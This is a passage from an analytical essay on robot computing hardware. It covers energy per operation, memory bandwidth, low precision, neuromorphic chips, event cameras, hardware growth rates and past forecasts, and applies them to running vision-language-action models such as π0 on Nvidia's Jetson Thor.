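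Real programs also run well below peak efficiency. Bukhari and colleagues measured π0.5 on Thor at 11.5 joules and 126 ms per inference, an average of 91 watts. One inference in their set-up takes roughly 4.5e12 operations, so Thor performed about 4e11 operations per joule (equivalent to FLOP/s per watt, since one watt is one joule per second). That is a fifth of its rated efficiency. With this measured figure, the brain's efficiency advantage over Thor at Carlsmith's default estimate rises to about 125 times.

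The gap matters more for a machine that runs on a battery than for one that is plugged in. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 500-watt computer in a factory robot arm costs only five cents an hour to run, and even a 50 kW computer would cost only five dollars an hour. A humanoid's 2 kWh battery would run the 500-watt computer for four hours, with nothing left for the motors, and the 50 kW computer for under two and a half minutes.

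### Why moving data costs energy

A chip sends a signal by charging a wire, and longer wires take more energy. Transistors have become much more efficient as they have shrunk, but wires haven't improved as much. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that the charge a wire needs per centimetre stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. They collected rough estimates of the energy that current chips use, given here in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule).

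| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 0.15 pJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Fetching one bit from separate memory | about 5 pJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 pJ |

Fetching a 16-bit weight takes about 80 pJ, and the two operations that use it for one token take 0.3 pJ in total. Each fetched weight has to be used for about 270 tokens before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch. π0's language model processes 800 tokens at once, so it uses more energy on arithmetic than on fetching weights. π0's action expert processes only about 50 at once, so it uses about five times as much energy on fetching weights as on arithmetic.

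Arithmetic and fetching the weights account for only a small part of the energy a robot's computer uses. For the π0.5 inference that took 11.5 joules, the same energy figures give about 0.7 joules for the arithmetic and 0.6 for fetching the weights. The figures vary between chips, so this is a rough estimate, but doubling both would still leave most of the energy unexplained. The rest goes to such things as moving intermediate results, control circuits and the ordinary processor. More than half of the 11.5 joules didn't pass through the GPU's own power supply.

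Better software can save energy without new hardware. Compiling π0.5 cut its energy per inference on Thor from 17.2 to 11.5 joules, mostly because the chip finished sooner.

### How far can ordinary chips improve?

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the two main costs of an operation:

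energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

They estimated that a 4-bit operation would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors, at 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules each. Even the lowest energy is about ten times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, because a switch that used much less would be unreliable. The wires would be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, with a capacitance between today's value and a tenth of it. The voltage would be 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

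The middle of the resulting distribution is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy. That gives 2.9e14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is large, and in a summary of the work Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

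At the central estimate, 1e15 FLOP/s would take 3.4 watts, less than the brain uses, and 1e17 would take 340 watts. If Carlsmith's default is right, the laws of physics don't prevent an ordinary chip from matching the brain's efficiency.

Real robots would probably fall short of this limit. Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and left out the long ones to memory, so the limit is of little use for a network like π0's action expert, which uses most of its energy fetching data from memory. They also assumed that chips will keep the low overheads of a circuit designed almost entirely for multiplication.

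Some technologies could go beyond the limit because the calculation doesn't apply to them. The calculation assumes a chip turns the energy stored in its wires into heat each time it switches. A reversible chip would recover and reuse most of that energy. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) presents this as the way forward, because conventional chips are "fast approaching practical limits". Ho and colleagues consider such a chip very challenging to build. Their calculation also leaves out chips that calculate inside their memory.

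### Lower-precision numbers

Thor's peak speed rises only fourfold when precision drops from 16 to 4 bits, to about 8e12 operations per second per watt. That would still cut the brain's efficiency advantage, at Carlsmith's default estimate, from 25 times to about six. Lower precision would be the easiest way to save power if a 4-bit multiplication took a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one.

Reducing numerical precision is the only one of the alternatives with extensive tests on general robot models. Bukhari and colleagues compared five ways of doing it on four vision-language-action models, in more than 180,000 simulated attempts. With plain rounding to 4 bits, π0.5 succeeded in 86.9 percent of attempts on a harder version of LIBERO with changed cameras, lighting and instructions, compared with 86.6 percent at 16 bits. At 3 bits, its success rate fell by about five percentage points.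 Another model, UniVLA, lost between 1.5 and 4.3 points at 4 bits.

But the 4-bit versions used more energy. The table shows π0.5 on Thor, with the same software running every version.

| | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory used | 7.2 GiB | 3.3–3.5 GiB |
| Time per inference | 186 ms | 213–260 ms |
| Energy per inference | 14.7 J | 16.9–17.7 J |

The software saved memory by storing the weights at 4 bits, but it had to convert numbers during every inference. It also left the action expert, the part whose speed depends most on fetching weights, at 16 bits. On an H100, π0.5 inference would be only 9 percent faster even if the layers that Bukhari and colleagues stored at lower precision took no time.

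Xu and colleagues did cut inference time on Thor from 73 to 44 ms by using a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers in FlashRT. Their software probably makes better use of Thor's low-precision circuits. If the chip's power draw stayed the same, the energy per inference fell by about 40 percent. So low precision can save power on a general robot model, but only with software written for that chip.

Xu and colleagues judged quality by comparing the robot's planned actions before and after the change. Bukhari and colleagues found in their tests that this comparison is a poor guide to how often the robot succeeds. Across their simpler methods, the error in π0.5's actions varied about twentyfold while the success rate stayed the same.

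### Memory among the arithmetic units

Moving a bit across the chip takes about an eighth as much energy as fetching one from separate memory, and fetching one from right beside the arithmetic unit takes even less. IBM's NorthPole, a research chip from 2023, therefore spreads its memory among its arithmetic units and fetches no weights from outside the chip while it runs.

A NorthPole chip has only about 224 MB of memory, and π0.5's 3.4 billion weights take up 1.7 GB even at 4 bits, so the model would need at least eight chips. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 of them. This is encouraging for robots, since a language model makes up most of a VLA, but IBM's best-known demonstrations don't include a robot model. Sixteen chips would also be hard to fit into a small robot, and sending signals between them would use extra energy.

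Other designs do the arithmetic in the memory itself, which saves the energy of moving the weights. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. But the currents are noisy, and converting them back into digital numbers uses some of the energy saved.

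### Chips built for one model

A general-purpose chip needs many transistors that do no arithmetic. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Some of the remaining transistors handle other number formats. But even if only a third of the chip's transistors are for 16-bit work, that third is still about ten times as many as the multipliers need.

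A chip built for a single model can leave out much of this overhead. In early 2026, the start-up Taalas went further and built the weights of an 8-billion-parameter language model into the circuits. The company claims about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. A B100 that had to read the same model's 16-bit weights from memory for each token could produce at most 500 tokens per second.

A robot with such a chip would need new hardware to run a better model. Physical Intelligence has gone from π0 to π0.7 in about two years, so a chip for one of its models could be out of date before the robots reached their owners. Permanent weights would also rule out the learning after deployment that Zhang and Deng propose. The approach makes more sense for a small network that rarely changes, such as one for balance, than for a VLA.

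### Chips that compute only when signals arrive

Neuromorphic chips copy two features of the brain. They store weights next to the circuits that use them, and those circuits work only when a signal arrives. Their artificial neurons send spikes, as real neurons do. When the input isn't changing, few of them fire, so the chip uses little power.

The best-known examples are Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, which has many small programmable processors. The table shows how much less energy they used than ordinary hardware. The last row is an estimate from a partial implementation.

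| Task | Neuromorphic chip | Compared with | Energy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising human actions | Loihi 2 | Jetson Orin Nano | over 100 times |
| Removing noise from sound, one step at a time | Loihi 2 | Jetson Orin Nano | 32 times |
| The same, with ten steps at a time on the Jetson | Loihi 2 | Jetson Orin Nano | 3.3 times |
| Running a small language model | SpiNNaker2 | GPU | 18 times |
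| Steering a simulated free-flying robot | Loihi 2 | desktop GPU | 17 times |
| Writing text with a 370-million-parameter language model | Loihi 2 | Jetson Orin Nano | 1.8–3 times |

The first result comes from *CLANE* (2026), where the network on Loihi 2 was also 16 times faster than a different network on the Jetson, but slightly less accurate. The sound results, from *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), depend heavily on how the Jetson was run. It used a tenth of the energy when it processed ten steps together. It also used 32-bit numbers while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, so better software might narrow the gap further. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) gives its figure for one request at a time, when a GPU is least efficient. A robot's computer also handles one request at a time, but with a VLA it processes hundreds of tokens at once.

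The robot experiment in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (Stewart, Leontie and colleagues, 2025) used a network with only about 5,000 weights to steer a simulation of Astrobee, a robot that floats inside the International Space Station. After a half-metre move, the robot ended up 20 cm from its target with Loihi 2 and 2 cm with the GPU, so some of the energy saving came with a loss of precision.

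Results from such small networks are weak evidence about large ones. Loihi 2 used 0.013 joules for about 10,500 operations, or 1.2 millionths of a joule per operation. Thor uses about 2.5 trillionths of a joule per operation when it runs π0.5, half a million times less. When a network is tiny, most of the energy goes to keeping the hardware switched on, and a desktop GPU uses even more energy for this than Loihi 2 does. The same caution applies to *All On-Board* (2026), in which Loihi 2 learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart using over 1,000 times less energy than an ordinary processor.

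The language model is the closest of these to a VLA. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put one block of it on a chip and estimated how the whole model would perform. It would write 41.5 tokens a second, compared with about 13 to 15 for similar-sized models on the Jetson, and use 0.4 joules for each token. It would also read a 1,000-token prompt, about as long as a VLA's input, with a quarter to half as much energy per token. But the Loihi model was less capable, averaging 39.6 percent on a set of language tests compared with 51.1 for one of the Jetson's models.

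*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a version of this language model with fewer active neurons. On Loihi 2, it should use 3.5 times less energy than the original for reading text and 5.4 times less for writing it, although these gains are again calculated. The original took up 24 chips, and at the same density π0.5 would need about 220.

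#### Can a robot model run on spikes?

Several groups have designed robot models for neuromorphic chips. *Spike-driven Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) and *SpikeVLA* (2026) report lower energy use than conventional models and success rates close to theirs, but the first estimates its energy use instead of measuring it on a chip.

In *Spiking World-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that their model succeeded in 98.25 percent of LIBERO attempts and would use 1.467 millijoules to plan a chunk of actions, nearly 8,000 times less than π0.5 used on Thor. A real arm running the model picked up and placed objects about as reliably as it did with conventional VLAs.

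This energy figure is also an estimate. Liu and colleagues counted the operations and assumed that each addition uses 0.9 pJ and each multiplication with an addition uses 4.6 pJ. At those rates, 1.467 millijoules is enough for at most 1.6 billion operations. π0.5 performs about 2.3 trillion multiplications with additions per inference, 1,400 times as many. Most of the saving therefore comes from performing fewer operations, and only a factor of about five comes from using less energy per operation.

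Spikes account for part of the reduction in work, because silent neurons require no computation. But the design also saves work in ways that would help on an ordinary chip. It runs the main network once per plan instead of 30 times, and that network doesn't process images. A small front end finds key points on the objects involved in the task, and the network receives only the positions of those points and of the arm. This suits a tidy table with known objects. If a child's hand appeared between the arm and the cup, the planning network would receive no information about it unless the front end had been trained to include hands.

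### Event cameras

An ordinary camera sends every pixel in every frame, even if the scene hasn't changed. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and sends a timestamped signal only when its brightness changes. A still scene therefore produces almost no data, and the camera reports fast movement without waiting for the next frame.

In *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024) combined an event camera with an ordinary camera that took 20 frames a second. Together, the two cameras detected cars and pedestrians with the latency of a camera running at 5,000 frames a second, but produced only as much data as one running at 45. A car at 108 km/h travels 1.5 metres between frames at 20 frames a second and 6 mm at 5,000. An event camera can therefore remove most of the wait for a new image, which a faster chip can't do.

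The power savings are largest when a neuromorphic chip processes the events directly. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites Speck, a chip that combines an event sensor with a processor and runs typical vision tasks on 0.7 to 15 milliwatts. These tasks are small compared with a VLA's.

Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *The More the Merrier*, tried something closer to a household job, putting plugs into the right sockets. Their networks chose a socket, identified it, kept track of the ones already checked and guided the arm, on one Loihi 2 board that used only milliwatts. The complete task worked in simulation, and they tested the main parts on a real robot. But the board couldn't take in data fast enough for the camera's full 640 by 480 pixels, so they shrank the image to 80 by 80, losing 98 percent of the pixels. They also had to attach a small vibrator to the camera, because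 it can't detect a stationary socket unless the camera is moving.

A general robot model would have trouble using an event camera, because VLAs learn from ordinary photographs and videos, which contain colours and stationary objects that the camera misses. Ordinary accelerators also process scattered data inefficiently. Grover and colleagues describe this problem with lidar, whose measurements leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

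Replacing only the camera would save little power. π0 processes all of its image tokens at every inference, whether or not anything has changed, so it would need just as much computation with an event camera. A network that updated only what had changed could save a lot of power while the scene was still. But when an arm with a camera on its wrist moves, almost every edge in the image moves too, so the savings would shrink when the robot was most active.

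## How fast is hardware improving, and when would the gaps close?

The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's robot computers doubled between 2018 and 2025, while the speed of the world's leading AI supercomputer grew more than 50-fold between 2019 and 2025. People call both trends compute scaling, so it is easy to apply the supercomputer growth rate to robots by mistake.

### Clusters grow by adding chips and power

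*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 clusters, which are large groups of accelerators that work together. The arithmetic speed of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to early 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year.

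The fastest cluster in the dataset, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, lists its successor, Colossus 2, as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips in November 2026. The computation used to train leading language models has grown faster still, about fivefold a year, partly because companies also train for longer.

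A robot can't add power like this. If its battery allows 130 watts for the computer, the computer gets faster only when chips do more work per watt. In the leading clusters, work per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. At these rates, a leading cluster becomes about 100 times as fast in five years, while a computer with a fixed power supply becomes just over four times as fast.

Even the growth in speed per chip depends partly on higher power use. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts. That is 4.5 kW per chip, including cooling and other equipment, compared with 1.5 kW for Colossus.

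### Speed per chip, per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that speed per chip has grown roughly 1.6 times a year since 2015. Some of this growth came from using less precise numbers, since going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip about eight times faster. Over ten years, that is 1.23 times a year, which would leave about 1.3 times a year for everything else. Pilz and colleagues cite a similar rate, 1.38 times a year, for AI chips in general at a fixed 16-bit precision. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits, so growth may well be slower over the next ten years.

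Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The estimate adjusts for precision, so a speedup from halving the number of bits doesn't count as a gain. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s it has grown about 32 percent a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. These figures all cover data-centre chips, and nobody seems to publish a similar series for robot computers.

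Estimates of how fast energy efficiency is improving conflict. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches the 40 percent in its title. Epoch AI's newer overview repeats the 40 percent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 percent a year. The overview's example supports the lower figure. Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32 percent a year. Pilz and colleagues found a similar rate of 34 percent, so 1.3 times a year seems a fair estimate for a machine with a fixed battery.

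Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the physical limit for ordinary chips is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. At 1.34 times a year, chips would reach that limit in 18 years, so the growth rate shouldn't be extrapolated very far.

### Memory bandwidth and links between chips

Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. In an older study of 47 accelerators released between 2010 and 2023, Epoch AI found that bandwidth per chip doubled every 4.1 years, or grew about 18% a year, while 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years.

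Data-centre chips have improved faster since then. Bandwidth rose from about 2,000 GB per second in the A100 of 2020 to 8,000 in the Blackwell chips of 2024, a factor of 1.41 a year. Part of that gain came from larger chips that draw more power, so only some of the gain is available to a robot.

The total memory bandwidth of all AI chips sold is growing much faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each, and most of the growth comes from selling more chips. The total is a good guide to how many chatbot users or remote robots the world's data centres can serve, but it is almost no help in estimating how quickly one chip can respond to one robot.

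Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer measure of how much work data centres can do when running AI agents, which takes memory and links between chips into account. This capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times, so arithmetic alone understates how fast data centres are improving at running models. The newer measure is also a total over many chips.

Links between chips have no single growth rate. PCI Express, the standard connection between a processor and an accelerator, went from 32 GB per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, growing by a factor of 1.12 a year. Nvidia's own link, NVLink, reaches 900 GB per second on the H100, seven times the 2023 PCI Express figure. Thor's developer kit has four 25-gigabit Ethernet connections, according to Nvidia's *Introduction to Jetson*. Together they carry 12.5 GB per second, about a seventieth of the H100's link. More bandwidth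 doesn't shorten the fixed delay before each message arrives, and that delay was the main obstacle to splitting π0 between two Thors.

| What is growing | Times per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5 | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Memory bandwidth of all AI chips sold | 4.1 | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Speed of the leading clusters | 2.5 | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
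| Speed per chip | 1.6 | since 2015 | Epoch AI |
| Speed per dollar | 1.49 | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.18 | 2010–2023 | Epoch AI |
| PCI Express bandwidth | 1.12 | 2011–2023 | Epoch AI |

### Three generations of robot computer

Nvidia's Jetson AGX modules are the closest thing to a record of how much computing power robots can carry. The table compares the top model of each generation. Xavier's 16-bit speed is calculated from its 64 matrix units and their clock speed, and Orin's comes from the *RhinoVLA Technical Report*. Xavier's other figures and its power settings come from Nvidia.

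| | AGX Xavier (2018) | AGX Orin (2022) | AGX Thor (2025) | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) | 32 | 275 | 2,070 | 1.81 |
| 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 11 | 43 | 258 | 1.57 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 137 | 205 | 273 | 1.10 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 30 | 60 | 130 | 1.23 |
| 16-bit speed per watt (TFLOP/s) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.27 |
| Bandwidth per watt (GB/s) | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.89 |

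The advertised speeds exaggerate the progress because Thor's is for 4-bit numbers and the other two are for 8-bit numbers. Nvidia says that Thor has 7.5 times the computing power of Orin and 3.5 times the energy efficiency. When both use 16-bit numbers, Thor has 6 times the computing power and 2.8 times the energy efficiency.

Bandwidth grew by only 10 percent a year, even though maximum power more than quadrupled. At full power, Thor has less than half as much bandwidth per watt as Xavier, though the comparison is a little unfair because most of the extra power goes to arithmetic. Nvidia also sells a smaller Thor module, the T4000, which has the same 273 GB per second of bandwidth, uses at most 70 watts, and has a bit more than half the arithmetic speed. The T4000 should run the denoising steps in π0 about as fast as the full Thor, since those steps depend almost entirely on bandwidth.

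Slow growth in bandwidth is partly Nvidia's choice. All three modules have a 256-bit memory connection, so the whole gain came from sending bits faster over the same number of wires. A 512-bit connection would double the bandwidth in one generation, but would need more memory chips, more power and a larger board. Tesla's Hardware 4 has eight times the bandwidth of Hardware 3, which came out four years earlier, although Musk blamed a bug for part of that difference. On-board bandwidth therefore doesn't grow at a steady rate, and could jump whenever a manufacturer decides that robots need more.

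### How many years would it take?

If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, the time it takes to close a gap is:

years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The gap is the required value divided by the current one, and ln is the natural logarithm. By Jiang and colleagues' calculation, Thor can run π0 at 19 Hz, so reaching 100 Hz means closing a gap of 5.3 times. At an illustrative growth of 1.3 times a year:

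ln(5.3) / ln(1.3) = 1.67 / 0.26 ≈ 6 years

A B100 has about 30 times Thor's memory bandwidth, so at the same growth rate a robot module would match it in about 13 years. The table repeats both calculations with the growth rates found above.

| Trend | Times per year | π0 on Thor, from 19 to 100 Hz | Thor's bandwidth to a B100's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the leading clusters | 2.5 | 2 years | 4 years |
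| Speed per chip | 1.6 | 4 years | 7 years |
| Bandwidth of data-centre chips, 2020–2024 | 1.41 | 5 years | 10 years |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 | 6 years | 12 years |
| Bandwidth per chip, 2010–2023 | 1.18 | 10 years | 20 years |
| Bandwidth of Jetson modules | 1.10 | 17 years | 34 years |

For π0 on Thor, the last row is the most relevant, because memory bandwidth limits every stage of inference in Jiang and colleagues' model. Seventeen years from Thor's release would be 2042. Arithmetic would also have to get somewhat faster, since it alone takes about 10 ms at the speed they assume, but arithmetic speed is growing fast enough that it wouldn't delay that date.

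Even well-tuned real software probably starts closer to 12 Hz. Closing the gap from there would take a speedup of more than eight times. At the rate Jetson has been improving, that would take over 21 years if the software doesn't improve.

The second gap comes partly from power and partly from memory. A Blackwell chip draws about 1.3 kW, ten times as much as Thor, and its stacked memory delivers about three times the bandwidth per watt. A 130-watt module with the same bandwidth per watt would have about 800 GB per second, three times what Thor has now. That would cover most of the way from 19 to 100 Hz without waiting for hardware to improve further, but the memory is expensive and hard to get.

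### The target moves too

These calculations assume that the robot will run the same model in 2042 as it does today. If the work per inference grows by a factor of m each year while the hardware grows by a factor of g, the formula becomes:

years = ln(gap) / (ln(g) − ln(m))

If models grow faster than hardware improves (m > g), the gap never closes. Physical Intelligence's models grew from 2.7 billion parameters in π0 to about 5 billion in π0.7 in roughly two years, a growth factor of 1.36 per year. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but if latency grows in proportion to model size, bandwidth growth of 1.10 or even 1.18 times a year can't keep up.

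A single increase in model size has a similar effect. The hypothetical 9.1-billion-parameter version of π0 would run at 3.9 Hz on Thor, so it would need to run 26 times as fast to reach 100 Hz. That would take 19 years if hardware improves by a factor of 1.18 a year, and 33 years if it improves by a factor of 1.10.

More efficient models shorten the wait, sometimes greatly. About half of π0's 53 ms inference time on Thor goes to its ten denoising steps. With two steps, an inference would take about 32 ms, which is still 3.2 times too long for 100 Hz. At Jetson's rate of improvement, the wait would fall from 17 years to 12. Wu and colleagues cut π0.5 to two steps, and their robot folded shirts slightly less reliably.

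Combining fewer denoising steps with lower precision might, in theory, close the gap without new hardware. For the most heavily optimised π0.5 on Thor, using two steps instead of ten would cut the minimum memory time from 17.5 to about 8 ms. Real software would be much slower. If the measured times shrank in the same way, each inference would take nearly 30 ms, a rate of about 35 Hz.

Jiang and colleagues cite a speed-up of up to fivefold from careful programming alone. At Jetson's rate of improvement, hardware would take 16 years to match that. But programmers can remove wasted time only once, and the 19 Hz figure already excludes it.

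Better algorithms have reduced the computing needed to train AI models. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, a 1.7-fold reduction each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Both rates are faster than any per-chip improvement in hardware.

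These rates don't belong in the formula because they measure how much computing it takes to train a model, and a model that takes half as much computing to train doesn't necessarily take half as long to run. Developers also tend to use the efficiency gains to build a better model of the same size or larger. If a robot maker kept the task fixed and asked only for a faster model, the wait would probably shrink quickly. TurboVLA is an example, though gaining that speed may have weakened its understanding of language.

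### How did earlier forecasts turn out?

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the human brain's computing power in the 2020s. He estimated that this would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Nvidia's Thor developer kit, launched in August 2025 at $3,499, has a peak of 258 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In raw operations, the forecast came true roughly on time.

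But an instruction and a floating-point operation are different units. Moravec was counting the instructions of an ordinary processor, which can compare numbers, follow a branch in the program or look something up. Thor reaches its peak only when it multiplies and adds large blocks of numbers in the same way. Its ordinary processor has 14 cores running at 2.6 GHz. If each core completes four instructions per cycle, the processor executes about 150 billion instructions per second, nearly 700 times fewer than Moravec wanted. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplication and addition, so the peak figure is the better one for today's robots, though it would be wrong for the hand-written vision programs on which Moravec based his estimate.

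In his 2009 Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec was more cautious about robots and expected their computers to start rivalling human intelligence by about 2050. He still put the requirement at 100 trillion instructions per second. A chip reached that many operations per second about 25 years before his revised date, but no robot comes close to human ability yet.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gave the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing for each level of detail. The year was 2019 for emulating individual neurons and their spikes, which they estimated would take 1e18 FLOP/s. Summit, the leading AI supercomputer at the start of 2019, could perform about 3.5e18 FLOP/s at 16 bits and cost about $200 million, by Pilz and colleagues' estimate. At that price, 1e18 FLOP/s would have cost nearly $60 million.

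The forecast has still not come true. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, a million dollars at the end of 2025 bought average AI chips capable of about 9e16 FLOP/s at 16 bits, not counting the cost of the rest of the computer. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the computing power in the forecast will cost a million dollars around 2032, 13 years later than predicted.

The reason seems to be the growth rate they assumed. Their date for simulating the cell's chemistry, at 1e25 FLOP/s, was 2044. Going from 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s in 25 years requires growth of about 1.9 times a year, well above the 1.3 to 1.5 times that buyers have seen. Over 11 years, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 times a year compounds to a factor of almost 30.

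In 2015, AI Impacts projected the price of hardware that matches the brain, measured by how fast a computer can follow links in a large network. Matching the brain on this measure would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the time. AI Impacts expected the price to fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029, assuming a tenfold fall about every four years, or a factor of 1.8 each year.

Recent prices for the same measure are hard to find, so the best check is indirect. If each of the brain's signals takes one byte of memory traffic, a computer needs 18 to 640 TB per second of memory bandwidth. An H100 provides 3.35 TB per second and cost about $26,000 in 2025. Spread over four years of constant use, enough H100s to supply that bandwidth would cost about $4 to $140 an hour, counting only the chips. The projection therefore looks about right. But following links means jumping around in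 memory and between chips, which is far slower than reading data in order, so the true cost is probably higher.

### Shortages

Better chips are of little use to robot makers who can't buy them. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on ASML alone for its most complex machines. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the stacked memory that data-centre chips use. According to Epoch AI's overview, this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

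Memory is also the largest component cost. For chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, its share of component spending rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the share spent on the part that does the arithmetic stayed at 13 to 14 percent. AI chips used more than 90 percent of all stacked memory made in 2025, and memory prices jumped in early 2026. The 49 percent growth in performance per dollar doesn't include that jump because the data ends in 2025.

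The memory shortage affects Thor even though it uses the kind of memory found in phones and laptops. The same three companies make both this memory and the stacked memory used in data centres. Micron has said that stacked memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for everything else. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips pushed up memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles in 2025. Thor, a robot module with 128 GB of memory, is at least as exposed to price increases as those products.

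Robot computers also compete with data-centre chips for TSMC's advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips. No good figures exist for how much this has delayed robots, but Nvidia has a clear incentive to favour data-centre chips. It could sell an H100 for about $26,000 in the same year that it launched a complete Thor developer kit for $3,499.

Bandwidth for robots was getting more expensive even before prices jumped. Orin's developer kit cost $1,999 when it came out in 2022. Thor's kit, released three years later, has a third more bandwidth but cost 75 percent more, so a dollar bought about a quarter less bandwidth.

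## Is hardware the main obstacle, or software and data?

Moravec disagreed with his adviser, John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, about whether hardware was the main obstacle. In the early 1970s Moravec was programming a mainframe to judge distances by comparing two images. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that the machine was far too slow to do this in real time, and so much further from being able to do the work of a whole nervous system. McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

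McCarthy believed for decades that software was the main obstacle. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that if a computer needs a huge amount of calculation to match a person, its programmers don't understand how people do the task. His example was chess, where Deep Blue did many millions of times as much computation as he thought necessary.

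The history of robotics fits Moravec's view better. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about one MIPS until around 1990. When workstations reached 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s, robots began to drive long distances at speed, although their software was improving too. At one MIPS, a single inference of π0's language model would take 37 days. McCarthy could have answered that π0 is wasteful. Nobody has found an efficient program in 50 years, although nobody can prove that one doesn't exist.

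Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power were less solid than his argument. They rose from 1e12 operations per second in 1974 to 1e13 and finally to 1e14 as he changed his method.

The history of computer Go supports both men's views. In 2007 McCarthy blamed the weakness of Go programs on missing ideas. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a top professional in 2016, relied on new ideas and examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. But it evaluated those positions with large neural networks, which no computer of the 1970s could have run fast enough.

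### Scarce data or small computers?

Many robotics researchers now say that the main shortage is data. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but there is no comparable stock of recorded movements. The biggest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). In 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, Yao Maoqing, an executive at the robot company AgiBot, estimates that there is more than 10,000 times as much language data as robot data. Yao thinks robots may need about 100 million hours of data to do common household tasks out of the box with a basic success rate of 70 to 80 percent.

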